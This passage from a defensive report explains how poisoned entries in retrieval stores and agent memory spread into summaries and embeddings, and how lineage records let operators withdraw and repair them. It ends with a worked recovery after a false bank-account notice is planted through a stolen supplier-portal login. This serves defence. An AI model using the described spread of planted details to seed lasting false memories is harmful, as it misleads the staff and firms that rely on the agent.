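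Agent memories are harder to clean because the copies no longer share the original's wording. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found that the usual form of forgetting only lowers a record's priority, and that deleting a record by hand leaves the summaries and embeddings made from it in place. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how often a planted detail spreads to derived memories. They added 71 sentences with invented details, such as a door code, to long conversations and had a language model write the memory. The exact detail reached a derived memory in 60 of the 71 cases. A false account number would probably spread as easily.

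### Withdrawing everything that came from the poison

Finding such copies requires lineage, the recorded links from each entry back to its origin. Xu and colleagues store the document, source, version, ingestion batch, parent chunk and embedding model with every vector. An operator can then withdraw one entry, a batch or everything from a source by changing a state in the control database, without rebuilding the index.

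In their test, removing entries by source, by batch or individually eliminated all the poison. Collateral removal of clean entries was about 83% by source, 43% by batch and zero by individual entry. The zero assumes that the investigator has already identified every poisoned entry.

Memories need an additional rule for recording their parents, because an agent may read many texts before writing a memory. Ameur and colleagues compared a strict rule, which records everything in the model's prompt as a parent, with a looser one, which records only the three texts whose vectors are closest to the memory's. After the source messages had been erased, the looser rule left recognisable traces of 13 of the 71 planted details. The strict rule left none, but it also withdraws memories that the poison did not influence.

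The loss depends on how much the agent reads before it writes. If an operator withdraws a random share p of the source messages, and each memory drew on f of them, the expected share of memories lost is about

1 − (1 − p)^f

With p = 1%, a memory based on four messages has a 3.9% chance of being withdrawn, and one based on 100 has a 63% chance. Ameur and colleagues measured losses of 3.8% when the agent wrote from four messages at a time, and 73% when it wrote from whole sessions and earlier summaries. Northmere's agent should therefore write notes from short extracts.

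Their system, Linera, also makes backup copies unreadable. It encrypts each memory under a key that depends on the keys of its parents, so destroying one source's key makes everything derived from that source unreadable. Before destroying a key, Northmere should save a copy of the poison outside the store, because investigators will need the evidence.

Withdrawn memories often also contain useful information, and the agent can rewrite them from the sources that remain. In one of Ameur and colleagues' tests, withdrawing 1% of the messages lowered an answer-quality score from 28.5 to 16.1, and rewriting the memories raised it to 26.9.

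*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws every affected item before repairing any, so that the agent cannot use a false summary while a program rewrites it. A repaired item returns only after it has passed a test and the items it depends on have been repaired. Six existing memory systems, which do not follow this procedure, left 69.8 to 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent.

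MemoRepair left none, but this follows from its design and requires a complete lineage record. The paper reports that it recovered 91 to 94% of what a full repair would recover, but after deletions this was only 22% of the candidates for repair on one benchmark and 5% on the other, and the rest stayed withdrawn.

An error can return if the repair is too narrow. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes recomputing only the claims and tool results that depended on a faulty memory. On its controlled benchmark, this used fewer resources than a broader repair guided by a language model, but the failure recurred in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the broader repair.

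### The five cases

| Case | Effect of a deadline for new entries | What recovery requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsider's passage | Limits exposure unless the checker approves the notice | Withdraw the notice and everything the agent wrote from it |
| 2. Edited passage | None if the edit bypasses ingestion, because the chunk is already trusted | Restore the text from the signed contract and review answers given since the edit |
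| 3. Steered vector | Limits exposure only if the change came before ingestion and the checker recomputes vectors | Recompute the vector and look for others from the same writer |
| 4. Missing or old passage | None, because nothing new arrives | Restore the rule, rebuild the index and find the answers given without it |
| 5. Authorised falsehood | Limits exposure only if the checker doubts an approved writer | Withdraw the note and its copies, and review the writer's other entries |

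### Withdrawing the false notice at Northmere

Suppose an attacker steals a haulage company's login to the supplier portal and uploads the false notice. The pipeline indexes it at 02:00 on Tuesday 12 May. At 10:00 on Wednesday 20 May, Delta Castings telephones about an unpaid invoice. Northmere then proceeds as follows:

1. Accounts staff ask the bank to recall the payment and hold all others to accounts that changed since 12 May.
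2. An administrator opens the log for the clerk's question, finds the notice in first place and revokes it at 10:30. It has been visible for eight days and eight and a half hours. The administrator keeps a copy for the investigation.
3. The investigator chooses a scope. The whole portal holds 1,800 notices, that night's batch 40, and the stolen login three. Since the evidence points to the login, Northmere withdraws those three. Two turn out to be genuine notices about opening hours, which return after the haulage company confirms them by telephone. If the attacker had broken into the portal itself, Northmere would have to withdraw far more.
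4. The log shows that the notice reached nine prompts. After reading them, the agent saved two memories and prepared one payment form, and it later used one of the memories in a weekly summary. Northmere withdraws all four items, then has the agent rewrite the summary from the remaining sources.
5. The administrator removes the file from the portal's upload folder, since the next import would otherwise index it again. The notice's identifier and hash go on a list of revoked entries that the restore program applies to every backup. Northmere keeps the list for as long as any backup contains the notice.
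6. The administrator builds a new index, clears the cached answers and runs the fixed test queries about bank accounts. The telephone rule should rank first, and neither the notice nor the agent's two memories should appear. Northmere then signs the new snapshot.
7. A manager contacts the clerks behind the nine questions, because some of them may have copied the false rule into emails or their own notes, which the store's lineage does not cover.

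A two-hour deadline would have hidden the notice by about 04:00 on the first night, before any clerk arrived, unless the checker had approved it. Steps 1, 4 and 7 would then have been unnecessary.
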